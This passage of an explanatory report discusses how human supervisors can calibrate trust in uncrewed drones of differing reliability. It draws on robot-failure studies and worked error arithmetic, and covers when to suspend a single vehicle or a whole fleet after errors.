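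The case for naming the vehicle that erred comes mostly from studies designed to answer other questions, including the one with fighter pilots. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 participants solve puzzles with a robot arm that sometimes froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. Participants rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures, and even a vague admission that something might have gone wrong helped.

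But an acknowledgement that raises trust in a drone that is still only 70% accurate could lead the supervisor to accept more of its errors. The robot also apologised whenever it acknowledged a failure, so the apology may have produced much of the benefit. A plain message naming the drone, the wrong label and the correct one would show the supervisor which drone made the error, without an attempt to restore trust in it.

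Tabatabaei and colleagues also found that a robot that repeated one kind of failure lost less trust than one that failed in different ways. A predictable fault is easier to work around, so a message that identifies both the drone and the kind of error may help. But a familiar fault can still be serious, and supervisors should not check less just because they are used to it.

Removing the weak drone makes the supervisor's task much simpler but loses 70 correct labels. Repairing it is better if there is time. Raising its accuracy to 98% would prevent 28 errors, while making the other three drones perfect would prevent only six.

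Operators may quickly come to see a repaired drone as reliable again. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people online videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then asked them to predict its success. A success straight after a failure restored the robot's perceived reliability. One success may be too little evidence for trusting a drone, because one that is still only 70% accurate has a 70% chance of getting its next label right. It would rarely get ten right in a row, whereas a drone that is 98% accurate would do so 82% of the time. Checking ten images before trusting a repaired drone again would take 50 seconds.

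Separating good and bad sensors works only if the supervisors of the good ones also help check the bad ones. In a hypothetical fleet of 16 drones, four are weak, and four supervisors have 500 seconds each. If every supervisor has one weak drone and checks only that one, together they catch 120 errors. If one supervisor has all four weak drones, that person can check only 100 of their 400 images and catches 30 errors. The other three check reliable drones and catch two errors each, bringing the total to 36. That is no better than giving all four supervisors mixed fleets and having them spread their checks evenly.

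Mixing types of sensor within a fleet is still useful because a camera and a radar are less likely than two cameras to fail for the same reason, so one can expose the other's errors. But they will probably differ in reliability, which gives the supervisor more to keep track of. Variety alone is also unlikely to keep trust specific to each sensor, as Ross's results with pairs of robots suggested.

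Training supervisors on drones of mixed reliability could plausibly help, but this is untested. In the experiment by Hurault and colleagues, aircrew became much better at checking in 45 minutes, but they did not have to learn which drone to doubt. A course for supervisors could include one weak drone in each exercise and change which one it is, so that trainees learn to find the weak drone rather than to distrust a particular one. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, the US Navy instructor Mark Jbeily argues that pilots also need live flights with the drones and thorough debriefs about why a drone did what it did. This is his opinion rather than an experimental result, but a debrief would be a natural place to explain which drone erred and why.

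Simulators could provide much of the practice. Naval Aviation News' *F-35 Pilots, Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics in Joint Simulation Environment* (2026) describes a demonstration in which F-35 pilots worked with simulated uncrewed aircraft. Researchers could use a similar simulation to compare pilots trained with a mixed fleet to pilots trained with uniformly good drones.

### When to suspend one vehicle and when to suspend the fleet

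In April 2026, a YFQ-42A uncrewed combat aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, and its maker, General Atomics, paused flight testing of the whole type for about six weeks. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated for the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed after a software update. During the pause, the Air Force flew the YFQ-44A, a rival design from another company, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*.

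That was a sensible boundary, because other YFQ-42As could easily have had the same fault, while another company's aircraft was less likely to share it. But the maker's name will not always be the right guide to which aircraft share a fault. The magazine distinguishes the autopilot, which handles basic flying, from the mission software, which chooses manoeuvres and comes from other suppliers. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that several uncrewed aircraft had flown together using Hivemind, mission software from Shield AI. A fault in Hivemind could affect every aircraft that runs the same version, whoever built the airframe. Supervisors therefore need a list of the software and main parts in each vehicle.

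Supervisors usually have to make the decision before they know what caused the errors, but the pattern of errors offers clues. The responses in the next table are based on the argument about common causes, not on tests with supervisors.

| Pattern of errors | Likely cause | What to suspend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One drone is wrong where others with the same software are right about the same targets | Damage or a faulty part | That drone |
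| Drones with the same software misread the same kind of target in different places | A software flaw | Automatic labels from every drone with that version |
| Drones of several makes fail together in one area | Jamming or weather | The affected sensors in that area |

Fog may blind every camera in an area but leave the radars working, so the operator should suspend the cameras but not necessarily the drones. Jamming the position signal is more serious because it can affect navigation as well as labels. In both cases, the vehicles may work normally again once they leave the area.

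Suspending the fleet is worthwhile if the chance of a shared fault, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm of a suspension. If the fault would do ten times as much harm as a suspension, any chance above 10% justifies suspending the fleet. In the earlier shared-flaw example, one error raised the chance to 79%, far above that threshold. If the other drones had long good records, the chance could be well below 10%.

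Suspension does not require landing the drones if only the labels are in doubt. The drones can keep flying and sending images while the supervisor checks each label before accepting it. But a person then has to do that work, and in the example, judging all 400 images would take more than half an hour. In *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025), 20 students steered a target marker by hand while automation for one, two or three other tasks failed for up to three minutes in total. More widespread and more frequent failures increased workload and reduced trust and performance, though not at every step. A supervisor who suspends a whole fleet's labels will therefore need either fewer images or more people to check them.
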